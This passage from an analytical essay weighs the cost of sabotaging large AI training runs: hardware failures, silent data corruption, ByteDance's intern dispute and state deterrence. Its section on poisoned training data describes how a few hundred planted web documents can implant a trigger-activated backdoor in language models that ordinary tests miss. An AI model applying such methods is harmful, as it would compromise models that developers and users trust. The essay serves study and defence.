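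The useful-time figures for both Gemini generations come from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). The figure for Meta's later job comes from Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. The last column shows what the same share of lost time would cost on the $500 million run, though the companies may not all measure useful time in the same way:

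| Run | Chips | Useful time | Loss on a $500 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | up to 16,384 GPUs | over 90% | under $50 million |
| Gemini 1.0 | TPUs, at a smaller scale than Gemini 2.5 | 97% | $15 million |
| Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 TPUs | 93% | $35 million |
| ByteDance's model | 9,600 GPUs | up to 97% | at least $15 million |
| Meta's later job | about 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% | $15–25 million |

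A saboteur who could only cause ordinary interruptions would add little to these losses. At $87,000 each, about 58 extra interruptions would waste one more day's worth of computing. At Llama's failure rate, a 100-day run would have nearly 780 unexpected interruptions even without sabotage. An attack that shut down the whole site would be more expensive, because spare machines in the same place would not help.

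Larger clusters may be more fragile. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to recover, leaving 44% of the time for training. They propose dividing the GPUs into groups, so that one group can restart while the others continue. By their calculation, this would cut the delay to three minutes and raise the share of time spent training to 80%.

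The 44% estimate for useful time may be too pessimistic. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 50 minutes, and useful time would be about 80% even without the new method.

### Corruption that nobody notices

Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it is the closest accidental equivalent of hidden sabotage. The chips constantly combine their results to update the weights, so one wrong result can spread through the whole model.

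*TrainSDC* (2026) warns that the damage may become visible only later, or may stay hidden and make the finished model worse. In its experiments with injected faults, some damage faded as training continued, while other damage lasted longer. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that faulty machines from real data centres can also cause hidden damage. Pre-training on them gave much the same prediction error as on healthy machines, even though the weights drifted away from those of the healthy runs. Some fine-tuning runs on the faulty machines failed completely.

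Meta's later job had 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The job still spent at least 95% of its time training, so much of the investigation probably took place while it ran. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of tests to find the source of one such fault. Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic tool detects only 70% of these faults in ByteDance's data centres.

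Google reran about 0.25% of Gemini 2.5's training steps because it suspected silent corruption. Only 6% of the reruns confirmed a hardware fault, or about one in 6,700 of all training steps. Repeating a calculation is a good way to catch a chip that sometimes gets it wrong, but it's much less useful against tampered code or data, which can produce the same bad result every time.

Old checkpoints limit the loss from any kind of corruption, and they take up fairly little storage. Llama's checkpoints were at most 4 gigabytes per GPU, or about 66 terabytes in total. Keeping one a day for 100 days would have filled less than 3% of Meta's pre-training storage system. But the developer still has to work out when the damage began, and a saboteur with enough access could damage the old checkpoints too.

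### Poisoned training data

An attacker can interfere with training without access to the developer's computers, because much of the training text comes from the public web. In data poisoning, the attacker plants documents there, hoping the developer will collect them. The aim is often a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger phrase appears. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

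Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many documents this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

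The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, while 100 were not enough. The largest model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. When existing models were fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

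By the standard formula, the smallest model cost about $70 to train and the largest about $33,000, or about 470 times as much, yet the attacker needed the same number of poisoned documents for both. Earlier studies had assumed that attackers must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make poisoning harder as models grow. If the new result holds for frontier models, spending more on training will not make this attack more expensive.

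That is far from certain, since Grok 4 used about 25,000 times as much computation as the largest model in the experiment. Producing gibberish after a trigger is also a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on this question inconclusive. In a further experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The attacker must also get the documents past the developer's data filters, a step the researchers skipped by putting them directly into the training set.

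A backdoor like this would not destroy the value of a $500 million run either. The model would still work for everyone who didn't use the trigger, and the developer might be able to remove the backdoor with further training. The developer would have to start again only if it could not remove the backdoor or could not convince customers that the backdoor was gone.

The cost of other kinds of sabotage doesn't automatically rise with the cost of training either. The difficulty of breaking into a network depends on its security, and an insider may already have access. The developer can raise the attacker's cost by spending more on protection. For a $500 million run, 1% of the budget would provide $5 million for extra security.

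### The ByteDance intern

The best-known accusation of deliberate interference with AI training is against an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had sabotaged the company's model training. The posts put the damage as high as $10 million, according to *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024). ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with training. But it said that claims of tens of millions of dollars in losses and 8,000 GPUs being involved were "seriously exaggerated", and that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

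ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in Beijing. It sought 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million (Insurance Journal, 2024), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The company alleged that Tian had tampered with the code of a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources (TechNode, 2024).

Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigations, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. Company insiders said he blamed another intern, Marketing-Interactive reported. There seems to be no public report of a ruling, so the accusation remains unproven.

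The $1.1 million claimed in the lawsuit is probably a better guide to the damage than the rumoured $10 million. Although ByteDance had reason to play down the incident in public, in court it had reason to claim as much as it could prove. At $2 per chip-hour, $1.1 million would pay for 550,000 chip-hours, or less than three days on 8,000 GPUs. $10 million would pay for 26 days on the same cluster. A loss that large is possible over two months, but the cluster would have had to do almost nothing useful for nearly half that time.

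If the allegation is true, the intern acted out of anger about resources and needed almost nothing to carry out the attack because he already had access. The project's budget would have affected how much damage he could do, but probably not whether he wanted to do it.

### Sabotage between states

Governments could have a much stronger motive to interfere. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that major powers may soon deter one another from developing dangerous AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

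Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that a state would regard a rival's lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to its security. The state could threaten to disable the rival's project, for example with cyberattacks, and the rival could threaten the same in return. If both sides knew their projects were vulnerable, neither would have much reason to race for a monopoly. The three say they are describing a likely situation, not recommending attacks. They also argue that states already have the means and incentives to make such threats, and that careful management could prevent escalation.

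This motive is strategic, so it depends little on the cost of training. A government that feared for its survival might spend $1 billion, the budget RAND gives for the most serious state operations, to delay a $500 million run, though that would be a bad trade for a company. The government would have the same reason to attack if the run cost only $50 million, because it fears what the finished model could do.

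The comparison with nuclear deterrence has several weaknesses. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but no obvious event marks when an AI project becomes dangerous. Watching for the largest training runs might not be enough, because GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and the companies with published estimates use most of their research compute for work other than final runs. A state might therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat.

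It may also be hard to tell an attack from an accident. Llama's training stopped unexpectedly every three hours without anyone attacking it. A government might mistake a serious hardware fault for sabotage and retaliate, or it might mistake sabotage for a fault, in which case the attack would slow the project down but deter nobody.

The threat may also be too weak to deter a determined government. A nuclear strike does permanent damage, but a developer with clean checkpoints might lose only days or weeks to sabotage. Even if the whole run is ruined, the developer keeps its staff, its know-how and usually its chips. The attacking state would have to strike repeatedly while its rival improved its security and spread the work over more sites. Destroying data centres could do more lasting harm, but it would be an act of war and carry a far greater risk of escalation.
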